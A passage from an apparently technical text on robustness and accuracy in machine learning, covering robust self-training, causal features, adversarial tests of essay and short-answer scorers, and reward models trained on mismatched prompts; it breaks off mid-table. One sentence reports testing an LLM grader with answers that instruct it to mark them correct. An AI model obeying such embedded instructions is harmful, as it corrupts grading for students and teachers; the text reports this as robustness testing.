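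Raghunathan and colleagues also illustrate the problem with an example in which the true function is a staircase. A straight line through a few training points follows the staircase well. Adding augmented copies of those points teaches the model that the function is flat near each one. A smooth curve that is flat at only a few points can be far from the staircase elsewhere, but with enough points the model learns the whole staircase.

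#### Robust self-training

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), which studies the same staircase, notes that the additional points don't need human labels, because the straight line is nearly right almost everywhere and can label them. Robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019, uses this idea. Developers train an ordinary model on the labelled examples, use it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs, and then train a second model on both sets, with one loss for accuracy and another for robustness.

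In the three-weight example, the second model must fit the labelled example and be unaffected by the adversary's change, so its first two weights still lie on the line. With unlimited unlabelled inputs, training can select the point on the line whose outputs are closest, on average, to the ordinary model's. This means minimising $w_1^2 + 5w_2^2$ instead of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which gives weights of $(5/3, 1/3)$.

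| Training | Weights | Standard error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 2) | 4 | at least 8 |
| With the altered copy | (1, 1, 2) | 6 | 6 |
| Robust self-training | (1.67, 0.33, 2) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The second model is better than the one that labelled its data. Because $x_2$ varies a lot in the unlabelled inputs, training avoids giving it much weight, while the copy provides correct information about the sum of the weights. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear models with noise-free labels and unlimited unlabelled inputs, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the model that supplied the labels. Its worst-case error also equals its standard error.

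The guarantee does not cover neural networks, so the researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled photographs. The adversary could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Training method | Unlabelled photographs | Standard accuracy | Worst-case robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | No | 84.0 | 55.4 |
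| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7 | 63.1 |

Robust self-training improved robustness and standard accuracy for both methods. It recovered more than half, but not all, of the standard accuracy that adversarial training had lost. Ordinary self-training, the fairest comparison because it used the same photographs, was still 4.6 points more accurate than the better of the two robust models.

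There was no trade-off for rotations and small shifts of the whole picture. Training on the worst of ten random changes raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

#### What more data can do

Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had found the opposite on some datasets, where adversarial training raised accuracy with few examples and lowered it with many. Both findings can be right, because the drop can first grow with more data and then disappear. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a 2020 proof of this by Min and colleagues for a simple model with a weak adversary. If the adversary is strong enough to change the right answer, the drop remains even with unlimited data.

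Morris, Murray and Stinson (October 2026) make the limit more precise in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They compare the classifier with the best possible standard accuracy to the one with the best worst-case robust accuracy, without restricting the form of either. They prove that the two decision boundaries are at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart, where $\varepsilon$ is the adversary's limit. If the boundary of the most accurate classifier is smooth, the distance is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. The two classes are almost equally likely near that boundary, so moving it slightly reduces accuracy only slightly.

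The result assumes that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other with distance from the boundary. The constant also depends on the data, so the loss of accuracy at a particular $\varepsilon$ could still be large. The version for finite data needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$ examples, where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is at least $10^{15}$ examples for only ten features, and a photograph has thousands.

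A small loss of accuracy can also be permanent. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies data in which each class follows a normal distribution. Except in a special case, adversarial training on this data lowers standard accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data. Normal distributions overlap, so these classes don't meet Yang and colleagues' distance condition.

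### Whether standard accuracy is the right measure

A loss of standard accuracy may be acceptable if that accuracy came from spurious features. Binkyte and colleagues distinguish accuracy on data like the training data from interventional accuracy, which is accuracy after a change in the process that produces the data. For a medical model, the change might be a move to a hospital with different scanners. They argue that features that cause the outcome should still predict it after such a change, while shortcuts may fail. On this view, a model that stops using a shortcut loses only unreliable accuracy.

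*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates this trade-off with artificial data in which shape determines the label but colour also matches the label 98% of the time. An ordinarily trained model was nearly 99% accurate on the training data, but its accuracy fell to 14% when the relationship between colour and label reversed. A model that used only shape was about 85% accurate in both cases. If future inputs are a mix of the two patterns, the shape model is more accurate overall when more than about one in six inputs follow the reversed pattern.

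Results on real data are less dramatic. In experiments for *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020), people marked the words that justified each text's label, and researchers replaced other words with noise. In one experiment, accuracy fell by about 10% on familiar kinds of text and rose by 1.5% on unfamiliar kinds. In another, it fell by 6.2% on familiar text and by 2.3% to 5.5% on unfamiliar text, so the unmarked words were evidently still useful in new settings.

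*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for two models that answer questions about images. Training them on more images where a shortcut gives the wrong answer improved their accuracy on new kinds of misleading images but lowered it on ordinary ones. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often shortcuts fail in actual use.

#### Knowing which features are causal

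The causal argument requires someone to know which features cause the outcome. Binkyte and colleagues tested it by predicting which simulated patients would return to hospital. Their causal model had the highest standard accuracy of the five methods they compared, but they had given it the correct causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. It was also the only model that received the hospital's identity as an input, while the others had only a noisy indication of it. Hospital policy affects readmission in the simulation, so the comparison doesn't show that a model can discard shortcuts without losing accuracy.

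The method that did best on a hospital missing from the training data used only partial causal knowledge but trained on data from several simulated hospitals. Variety in the training data can therefore make up for some missing causal knowledge, although Binkyte and colleagues warn that this fails if the same misleading correlation holds everywhere.

The strongest evidence against the causal argument comes from *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024). For 16 prediction tasks on subjects such as health, income and voting, they selected the features that almost certainly influence each outcome. In every task, models that used all the features were more accurate than models that used only the causal ones, on both familiar and new populations. In the diabetes task, for example, the causal features include education and past smoking but not high blood pressure,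 because diabetes can cause it. High blood pressure can still help predict diabetes in a new population.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these datasets don't contain the kind of change that causal models guard against. In the three tasks they examined, many non-causal features had nearly the same relationship to the outcome in both populations. Some of the supposedly causal features had changed the most, which suggests that Nastl and Hardt had misclassified them or that hidden factors were involved. In an artificial dataset, Machlanski and colleagues found that using all the features worked better when their effects stayed the same, but using only the causal one worked better when the effects of the others reversed.

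These findings are compatible, because discarding a useful feature helps only if its relationship to the label will change enough, and that depends on the future data as well as on causation. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al., 2024) suggests a partial check, which is to test whether models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on new data. On many benchmarks this relationship is strong. It breaks down where spurious correlations reverse, and accuracy on familiar data is then no longer a good guide to which model to use. The check requires labelled data from the new setting, but not a causal graph.

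### Four sources of cost

Training on altered copies can lower standard accuracy for several reasons, each of which leaves different evidence. The model may have discarded useful features, some copies may have wrong labels, there may be too little data, or the model may have limited capacity.

If the model has discarded a useful feature, the drop in accuracy will remain even with more data, a larger model and carefully checked labels. The drop should shrink or reverse on test data where the feature is no longer correlated with the label. Developers can also test this explanation by hiding the feature from a model trained without the augmentation. If that model loses about as much accuracy, the missing feature is enough to explain the drop.

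To find wrong labels, people have to read the augmented copies. They should label a sample without seeing the original labels, as Tramèr and colleagues had people do for altered digits. If accuracy recovers after developers correct or remove the mislabeled copies and retrain, those copies caused the loss. Standard accuracy alone may not reveal the problem, so the test should include changes that alter the right answer. The same labeling mistake can occur in theoretical work. Liu shows that small changes can produce the worst possible trade-off in a quantum classifier, with robust accuracy equal to one minus standard accuracy, but points out that those changes alter the true class.

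A shortage of data leaves a large gap between accuracy on the training examples and accuracy on new ones, as in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. The loss of accuracy that comes with robustness should also shrink as developers add examples, including unlabelled ones. Because this loss can grow before it shrinks, developers need to test several sizes of training set, since two could easily suggest the wrong trend.

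A model with too little capacity fits even its own training data poorly, and a larger one does better. Yang and colleagues' results on handwritten digits show this. With the TRADES loss at a robustness weight of 6, their smaller network was 97.5% accurate on both training and test digits, compared with 99.2% on test digits after ordinary training. Their larger network lost no accuracy with TRADES. It reached 99.6% on both training and test digits, slightly above its 99.5% on test digits after ordinary training.

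Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, prove how much capacity a network may need to fit its training examples robustly. The amount depends on $\rho$, the ratio of the largest change an adversary can make to half the smallest distance between examples from different classes. When $\rho$ is tiny, robustness requires essentially no additional parameters. As $\rho$ grows, some datasets with $d$ features and more than $d$ examples require a first layer with at least $\rho^2 d$ units. With 1,000 features, this is 10 units at $\rho = 0.1$ and 810 at $\rho = 0.9$.

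These figures are for Euclidean distance. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, the hardest datasets require at least $d$ units once $\rho$ exceeds one half. Yang and colleagues' distances give a ratio of 0.29 for CIFAR-10 and 0.66 for SVHN, though real images may be easier to fit than the hardest datasets.

Limited capacity, discarded features and wrong labels can all cause poor accuracy on the training data. Training a larger network on the same reviews would help show whether capacity was the problem for Jia and colleagues' robust film-review network. If accuracy on those reviews didn't improve, the next step would be to check the word substitutions by hand.

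## Prompt Swap and Response Distortion in essay scoring

Training on altered copies can make a model more robust without lowering its accuracy on ordinary inputs. When Cho and colleagues trained essay scorers with Prompt Swap and Response Distortion, the scorers became much better at penalising irrelevant and scrambled essays, and agreed slightly more closely with human markers on ordinary ones. Earlier fixes to scoring systems had often made them worse at scoring ordinary answers.

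### The ASAP datasets and quadratic weighted kappa

The Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP) produced two public datasets. One contains short answers to ten questions in science and English, scored for content from 0 to 2 or 0 to 3. The other is the essay dataset introduced earlier, which contains essays by students in grades 7 to 10 on eight prompts.

| Prompt | Type of essay | Grade | Average length (words) | Score range | Essays with the lowest score |
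|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argument | 8 | 350 | 2–12 | 0.6% |
| 2 | Argument | 10 | 350 | 1–6 | 1.3% |
| 3 | Response to a passage | 10 | 150 | 0–3 | 2.3% |
| 4 | Response to a passage | 10 | 150 | 0–3 | 17.6% |
| 5 | Response to a passage | 8 | 150 | 0–4 | 1.3% |
| 6 | Response to a passage | 10 | 150 | 0–4 | 2.4% |
| 7 | Story | 7 | 250 | 0–30 | 0% |
| 8 | Story | 10 | 650 | 0–60 | 0% |

Prompts 3 and 4 share a scoring rubric, and so do prompts 5 and 6. Both rubrics require the lowest score for an irrelevant essay.

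Researchers usually measure a scorer's standard accuracy on ASAP with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), the measure of agreement introduced earlier. Its formula is

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(N-1)^2}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays that the human scored $i$ and the model scored $j$, and $N$ is the number of possible scores. $E_{ij}$ is the expected number if the model's scores were shuffled randomly among the essays. The factor $(N-1)^2$ cancels, so QWK compares the average squared gap between the two scores with the average squared gap expected by chance.

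Suppose a human gives five essays the scores 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and a model gives them 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2. The model is one point off on two essays, so the average squared gap is 2/5, or 0.4. Pairing every human score with every model score gives 25 squared gaps that add up to 32, an average of 1.28. QWK is therefore $1 - 0.4/1.28$, or about 0.69.

Adding two well-written essays on the wrong topic, which the human scores 0 and the model scores 2, raises the average squared gap to 10/7 and the average expected by chance to 88/49, so QWK falls to 0.20. But the ordinary ASAP test sets contain no deliberately irrelevant or scrambled essays, so a model can get a high QWK on these sets without being able to recognise either kind.

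### What earlier scorers missed

*Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) tested five scorers on 2,600 ASAP essays. Some tests changed up to a quarter of an essay's length by adding material such as song lyrics, false statements or repeated sentences, or by deleting the ending. Others shuffled the sentences or damaged the grammar.

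The researchers asked 200 people to mark some of the altered essays to find out what the scores should have been. Shuffling the sentences lowered people's scores by 24% on average, and repeating sentences lowered them by 16%. About 69% of people gave the shuffled essays a lower score than the originals, but 15% gave them a higher one.

EASE, an automatic scorer that uses hand-designed features, raised the scores of about 80% of altered essays, though usually only slightly. A recurrent neural network did much better, lowering the scores of 91% of essays with added material. The automatic scorers generally treated relevant and irrelevant additions alike.

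Kabra and colleagues also tested essays from BABEL, a program that turns three keywords into grammatical nonsense with an elaborate vocabulary. A BERT-based scorer gave these essays at least 87% of the available points on every prompt. The scorer followed a design that Liu, Xu and Zhu (2019) introduced in *Automated Essay Scoring based on Two-Stage Learning* to resist scrambled and irrelevant essays, but that robustness evidently did not extend to BABEL's essays.

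Liu, Xu and Zhu trained with earlier forms of both Prompt Swap and Response Distortion. They trained one network to judge coherence, using essays with shuffled sentences, and another to judge relevance, using essays written for other prompts. They gave both kinds of essay a score of zero. A final model combined the two networks' outputs with a general quality score and features such as length and the number of grammar errors.

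When half the test essays were shuffled, the quality score alone had a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.12, compared with 0.65 for the full system. When half were irrelevant, the figures were 0.17 and 0.88. Liu, Xu and Zhu removed the coherence and relevance scores for the test on ordinary essays, where the system reached a QWK of 0.773, higher than earlier systems. Their results therefore don't show whether keeping those scores would have reduced accuracy on ordinary essays.

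Singla and colleagues found that the same scorers could be both overstable and oversensitive. Shuffling an essay's sentences changed its score by an average of 10% for a network called SkipFlow and by 2% to 3% for two others, and about half of the changes were increases. But adding the words "loyalty gratitude friendship" made SkipFlow raise the score of every essay on one prompt, by half the score range on average. Many such words were rare in the training data and occurred mostly in essays with a particular score, so the scorers had learned them as spurious features.

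### Nonsense answers and the cost of repairs

Short-answer scoring has a similar problem. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, generated 25,000 wrong answers to the ASAP questions. Some were random characters, some were words or phrases from real answers or general English, and others were correct answers with their words shuffled. An answer counts as rejected if the scorer gives it zero.

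On average, a support vector machine that used answer length and short sequences of characters and words rejected about 77% of the nonsense answers, while a recurrent neural network rejected only 53%. The neural network did better on real answers, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the support vector machine.

The paper's title includes one of the answers that the support vector machine accepted as fully correct. For one chemistry question, it accepted more than 90% of the random strings. It had learned to reward pairs of letters such as "ns", which occurs in "constant", and "kg", which is important on its own.

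These character sequences are also a useful feature in the sense used earlier, because they help a scorer recognise misspelled words. A student who writes that pandas eat "bambboo" knows the answer, and the misspelling still shares "bam" and "amb" with the correct spelling. When Ding and colleagues removed character sequences and single words from the support vector machine's features, the model rejected every nonsense answer of most types, but its QWK on real answers fell.

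Adding features that describe sentence structure raised the rejection rate by less than 2 points. The best repair was to add 1,000 shuffled answers to the training data with a score of zero. The scorer then rejected most of each kind of nonsense, and its QWK fell less than with any other repair tested.

The zero label may have contributed to that loss. A marker who cares only about content might give some credit to "Bamboo Pandas eat like to", even though it is not a sentence. Training a model to score such answers zero could make it too harsh on real answers with muddled grammar.

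Ding and colleagues also tried filters that send suspicious answers to a person. One flagged answers in which more than 86% of the words were missing from a dictionary, which caught much of the nonsense and flagged 3.6% of real answers. Another flagged any answer containing a word absent from the training answers. It caught more nonsense but also flagged over half of the real answers.

Average rejection rates hide large differences between questions and training sets. In *A Multilingual Dataset of Adversarial Attacks to Automatic Content Scoring Systems*, Laarmann-Quante, Chandler and colleagues trained similar support vector machines on answers in four languages. On one question, a model trained on about 1,700 English answers rejected all the nonsense answers made from general English words, but a model trained on 300 of those answers rejected none. On another question, the model trained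 on the full set rejected all the nonsense answers made from words in real answers, but under 20% of those made from general English words.

### A scorer that reads the prompt

Researchers had usually trained a separate model for each ASAP prompt, but training on essays about a single topic doesn't teach a model what makes an essay relevant. Cho and colleagues instead trained six models, one for each rubric. One covered prompts 3 and 4, and another covered prompts 5 and 6.

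The scorer takes the essay and the prompt as input, and the prompt includes any passage students had to read. BERT turns each word or piece of a word into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. BERT can process only 512 pieces at a time, so the scorer splits longer texts into segments. Another layer combines the essay's vectors into a single summary, $z$.

The scorer then uses attention, a way of giving some parts of a text more weight than others, to compare this summary with the prompt. If $P_j$ is the vector for the $j$th piece of the prompt, the weights and the result are

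$$a_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad e_j = \frac{(zW^Q)(P_jW^K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad r = \sum_j a_j P_j W^V.$$

The model learns the matrices $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ in training, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The vector $r$ summarises the prompt in a way that depends on the essay. A last layer computes the score from $z$ and $r$, and training minimises the squared difference between this score and the human score.

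A model may not use the prompt it is given. In the original data, every essay comes with its own prompt, so checking whether the two match doesn't help predict the score.

### Prompt Swap

Prompt Swap adds copies of above-average essays to the training data with the wrong prompt and a score of zero. To score these copies correctly, a model has to check whether the essay matches the prompt. The method needs two prompts with a common rubric, so Cho and colleagues used it for prompts 3 and 4 and for prompts 5 and 6. They added two mismatched copies to each batch of 40 training essays for the first pair and to each batch of 16 for the second.

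They then tested the models on mismatched essays from the test set, again using only essays with above-average scores. They counted a mismatch as detected only if the model gave the essay the lowest score.

| Scorer | Mismatches detected, prompts 3 and 4 | Mismatches detected, prompts 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the essay | 2.5% | 0% |
| Reads the prompt, trained without Prompt Swap | 2.5% | 0% |
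| Reads the prompt, trained with Prompt Swap | 100% | 100% |

As expected, the scorer that read the prompt did no better than the one that didn't until its training included mismatches.

The attention weights give some idea of what the model learned. Prompt 3 is about a cyclist struggling with heat and thirst, and prompt 4 is about a girl whose family has moved from Vietnam to the United States. The model for these prompts gave the most weight to sentences that identify one of the stories, such as a sentence about sucking on stones to relieve thirst. Cho and colleagues compare this to how a human marker decides.

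But the sentence with the least attention weight was the instruction in prompt 4, which asks why the author ends the story with a particular paragraph. The model may therefore have learned to recognise which story an essay is about, not whether the essay answers the question. This is a conjecture, because attention weights are only a rough guide to what determines a model's output. A good test would be to score an essay that discusses the right story but answers a different question about it.

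### Response Distortion

Response Distortion picks two positions in an essay at random and shuffles the words between them. During training, it shuffles only essays with the lowest score, including Prompt Swap's mismatched copies. Cho and colleagues therefore could not use it for prompts 7 and 8, which have no such essays.

The test uses essays of every quality and counts a shuffled essay as detected if it scores lower than the original. This is a directional expectation test, so it doesn't measure accuracy. The table gives detection rates in per cent.

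| Share of the essay shuffled | Response Distortion in training | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompts 3 and 4 | Prompts 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | No | 38.5 | 42.8 | 21.8 | 10.3 |
| 25% | Yes | 41.6 | 44.8 | 43.0 | 24.7 |
| 50% | No | 39.8 | 65.2 | 32.2 | 17.7 |
| 50% | Yes | 43.9 | 74.2 | 75.6 | 51.6 |
| 100% | No | 60.1 | 100 | 51.6 | 26.8 |
| 100% | Yes | 65.3 | 100 | 97.5 | 83.8 |

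The improvement was large for prompts 3 to 6, where it was statistically significant at every level of shuffling. It was small and not significant for prompt 1, which has only about ten essays with the lowest score, roughly six of them in each training set. Prompts 5 and 6 also have few such essays but improved a lot, so the small number doesn't fully explain the result for prompt 1. Even after training, most models missed at least half of the essays in which only a quarter of the text was shuffled.

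### Why the method shuffles only the worst essays

Suppose an essay deserves a 3, but only a 1 once its words are shuffled. Keeping the label of 3 for the shuffled copy trains the model to ignore word order, while assigning a zero, as Liu, Xu and Zhu did, trains it to score too harshly. As a compromise, Kabra and colleagues subtracted from the original score the average number of points that people had taken off for the same kind of change. The resulting labels are right on average but wrong for many essays, and training on these copies brought only marginal improvements.

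Shuffling only the lowest-scoring essays avoids the problem. Cho and colleagues found that QWK fell when they shuffled essays with any score, though they don't say by how much. Wrong labels probably caused the drop.

Training on label-preserving changes normally makes a model invariant to them. Shuffling the words of the lowest-scoring essays preserves their label, but training on the shuffled essays made the model sensitive to word order, because shuffled text appears in the training data only with the lowest score. The model therefore learns to associate disordered words with a low score, and it applies this association to better essays too.

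For example, suppose a model gives an average of 0.6 to essays that deserve 0, because they resemble essays that deserve 1. It would also give their shuffled copies about 0.6, for a squared error of 0.36 each. The model can remove that error by subtracting 0.6 whenever the words are out of order, without changing the scores of ordinary essays. If it makes the same deduction for all shuffled essays, one that used to score 3 now scores 2.4.

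The example also suggests that the method relies on the model's mistakes, since a model that already gave every poor essay exactly 0 would gain nothing from detecting the disorder. The deduction may also be too small. The essay in the example deserves a 1, but a score of 2.4 would pass Cho and colleagues' test, which counts a fall of any size as a successful detection.

Shuffling the mismatched copies has a similar weakness, because the wrong prompt is enough to explain their score of zero. The shuffled copies still make disorder a more reliable sign of a low score, and unlike the original lowest-scoring essays, they include text from well-written essays.

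### Accuracy on ordinary essays

Cho and colleagues used a third method, Grade Match, for prompts 5 and 6, which students in different grades had answered. It changes the loss rather than the text, adding a term that pulls together the model's representations of essays with the same score and grade and pushes apart those of essays that differ in one of the two. On its own, it raised QWK from 0.818 to 0.829 on prompt 5 and from 0.823 to 0.837 on prompt 6.

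The next table gives QWK on unaltered test essays, averaged over five train/test splits. The last column shows the best earlier system in the comparison, a 2020 scorer by Ruosong Yang and colleagues that also uses BERT.

| Prompt | Without augmentation | With augmentation | Methods used | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.823 | 0.830 | Response Distortion | 0.817 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.719 | Response Distortion | 0.719 |
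| 3 | 0.695 | 0.716 | Both | 0.698 |
| 4 | 0.816 | 0.832 | Both | 0.845 |
| 5 | 0.818 | 0.833 | Both, with Grade Match | 0.841 |
| 6 | 0.823 | 0.839 | Both, with Grade Match | 0.847 |
| 7 | 0.842 | 0.842 | None | 0.839 |
| 8 | 0.763 | 0.763 | None | 0.744 |
| Mean | 0.786 | 0.797 | | 0.794 |

QWK rose on all six prompts where Cho and colleagues used augmentation. Without Grade Match, the mean would have been 0.795, so Prompt Swap and Response Distortion account for most of the gain. The increases on prompts 2, 3, 4 and 5 were statistically significant in comparisons across the five data splits.

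Prompt 3 gained the most, perhaps because only 2% of its essays have the lowest score, which leaves few examples of very poor work to train on. Cho and colleagues argue that the shared model benefits from the low-scoring essays on prompt 4 and from the additional ones that Prompt Swap creates. On prompt 3, Response Distortion alone raised QWK to 0.699, Prompt Swap alone raised it to 0.702, and the two together raised it to 0.716.

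If this is right, the gain in accuracy may have little to do with relevance or word order. Repeating the lowest-scoring essays unchanged in the training data might have produced some of it. Comparing that with training on the altered essays would show how much the alterations contributed, but Cho and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

### Whether the trade-off disappeared

Cho and colleagues present their methods as a way to avoid the trade-off between robustness and accuracy, for which they cite Su and colleagues' study of image classifiers. The claim holds in their own experiments, where the same scorer became more robust to two kinds of change without becoming less accurate on ordinary essays.

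This result doesn't contradict the earlier proofs of a trade-off, which concern the worst change an adversary can make, because Cho and colleagues measured performance on random changes from a fixed set. A marker can reject an irrelevant essay and still mark relevant ones correctly, so there was little reason in principle to expect a conflict between robustness and accuracy. The practical risk was wrong labels, and Cho and colleagues set conditions on the essays' scores to avoid them.

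The perfect detection of irrelevant essays is a narrow result, because each model was trained and tested on swaps between the same two prompts. A model could succeed by learning to tell an essay about the cyclist from one about the immigrant girl, without learning to judge relevance in general. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model would detect a memorised essay on a different topic.

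Das, Vadi and Yadav (2024), in *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection*, object to supervised detection in general because no training set can cover every irrelevant topic. They train their scorer only on relevant essays. It flags a new essay as off-topic if the essay's internal representation is too far from those of the relevant essays, using a distance that accounts for how much each feature normally varies.

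In tests on the ASAP prompts, the scorer caught between 83% and 97% of irrelevant essays taken from other prompts, depending on the prompt. Between 3% and 26% of the essays it flagged were relevant. These detection rates are below 100%, but the test was harder because the scorer had no irrelevant examples to learn from. Nobody has run Cho and colleagues' models on the same essays, so how well Prompt Swap handles unfamiliar topics is unknown.

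Cho and colleagues' comparison with earlier systems is weaker evidence than the comparison with their own baseline. Their system leads the best earlier one by 0.003, and they could not test whether this was statistically significant because they lacked the other systems' code and detailed results. Nearly all of the lead comes from prompts 7 and 8, where they used no augmentation. On the other six prompts, the two systems average almost the same, at 0.7948 and 0.7945. The lead is therefore mostly due to the scorer's design, which can process long essays and takes the prompt into account.

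The mean of 0.797 also uses the best combination of methods for each prompt. Choosing the best of several results on the test set tends to exaggerate performance, but the effect here is probably small because the best combination always used every method available for the prompt.

Cho and colleagues caution more generally that a model can get a high QWK even if it is poor at identifying the few students who are struggling or exceptional. Most students score near the average, so accuracy on them can be enough. A stable QWK could therefore hide a loss of accuracy on the few who don't.

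### Tests of newer scorers

More recent systems have overcome some of these weaknesses without training on altered copies. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 15,528 school essays scored from 1 to 6, and it reached a QWK of 0.87 on new essays. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a system in which GPT-5 models check each response for specific features and a simple statistical model turns the results into a score from 1 to 5. The responses were short answers about how to handle difficult situations at work or in class, taken from a test run by the company Walsh and Ivan work for.

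| Change to the response | DeBERTa: average change in score | GPT-5 system: average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | −2.10 | – |
| Shuffle the paragraphs | −0.06 | – |
| Repeat the whole response once | +0.93 | −0.29 |
| Add empty but impressive sentences | −0.05 | – |
| Restate the scenario | – | +0.01 |
| Pair with a question about a different skill | – | −1.42 |
| Pair with a different question about the same skill | – | −0.73 |

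DeBERTa penalised shuffled words heavily, by over four points for the best essays, even without an equivalent of Response Distortion. This suggests that the method matters less for newer models. But DeBERTa's scores hardly changed when whole paragraphs were reordered, and shuffling words in training might not have changed that.

The model's greatest weakness was its sensitivity to length. Repeating an essay once raised its score by at least one point in nearly 80% of cases. Including the essay three times raised the average score by 1.28 points, and essays that people had rated 2 or 3 gained about 1.5 points. Adding words typical of high-scoring essays had no such effect, so the model wasn't simply counting such words.

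Training on repeated essays would be an obvious remedy, but keeping their original scores would be too generous, because the people in Kabra and colleagues' survey took points off for repetition. Cho and colleagues' solution for shuffled essays would at least solve this labeling problem, because an essay with the lowest score still deserves it when repeated.

The GPT-5 system gave lower scores to repeated responses, and restating the scenario had no effect on scores even though it made responses 77% longer. Scores also barely changed when up to 30% of the characters were wrong, which is appropriate for a test that doesn't assess spelling. Adding a stock sentence about approaching the situation respectfully and without judgement raised the average score slightly, from 3.11 to 3.28.

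The system had more trouble with irrelevant responses. Pairing responses with a question about a different skill lowered the average score from 3.11 to 1.69, but only 35% received the lowest score. When the new question was about the same skill, such as collaboration, the average was 2.38 and only 13% received the lowest score. The system would have missed most of the mismatches by the standard Cho and colleagues used for Prompt Swap. However, their prompts were about very different stories, while a response about collaboration may contain sensible points for more than one question on that skill.

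Answers with no relevant content are easier to reject. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) replaced students' answers with fixed text, such as "I don't know" or an instruction to mark the answer correct, and the language model grading them rejected more than 90%. For fluent answers to the wrong question, Walsh and Ivan suggest a separate check that flags unusual responses so that the test's administrators can decide how to score them.

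## Reward models trained on mismatched prompts and responses

An essay scorer can't learn to check relevance if every essay in its training data answers the prompt it is paired with, and reward models have the same problem. Their training data consist of human choices between two responses to the same prompt. Both responses are usually on topic, so a model can often predict the choice without using the prompt, from features such as length or formatting. One remedy, similar to Prompt Swap, uses responses from other prompts.

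### Learning from preference pairs

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking items from paired comparisons. The reward model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x, y)$, and the difference between two rewards determines the probability that people prefer the first response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

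Training makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

If two responses have rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the model assigns a probability of 0.82 to people choosing the first. The loss is 0.20 if they chose the first response and 1.70 if they chose the second. Adding 10 to both rewards would leave the loss unchanged, because it depends only on the difference. The loss therefore doesn't train the model to give off-topic responses a low reward unless the data contain such responses.

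In the earlier example dataset, people prefer the longer response 80% of the time. A model that ignores the prompt can give the longer response a fixed bonus $b$. The best bonus satisfies $\sigma(b) = 0.8$, so $b = \ln 4$, or about 1.39. This lowers the average loss from 0.69, the value for pure guessing, to 0.50.

Reward models can be poor at detecting irrelevance. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had good responses rewritten in two longer versions, one of which drifted slightly off topic. An ordinary reward model scored the on-topic version higher 50% of the time, no better than chance.

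Reward models for mathematics, which learn from right and wrong solutions instead of preferences, also work well without the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used such a model to pick the best of 16 solutions to each problem. This raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5%, and accuracy was still 66.1% when they deleted the question from the reward model's input. A worked solution usually repeats the important numbers, which may make the question redundant. But the model doesn't ignore the question when it is there, because pairing solutions with the wrong question disturbed the rewards more than deleting the question did.

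### How RRM borrows responses

RRM, the method by Liu and colleagues, starts from a causal graph. The prompt and the two responses determine $S$, which measures how much better one response answers the prompt than the other. The responses alone determine $A$, the artifact, which covers length, formatting and stock phrases. $S$ influences the human preference, and $A$ may too. If the better response were always the longer one, ordinary preference data would not be enough to separate their effects. Changing the prompt separates them because it changes $S$ but not $A$.

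A program shuffles the dataset twice and lines up both shuffled copies with the original, so that each example is matched with two others that have different prompts. Here is a hypothetical case with three examples.

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg? | A (60 words) | B (20 words) |
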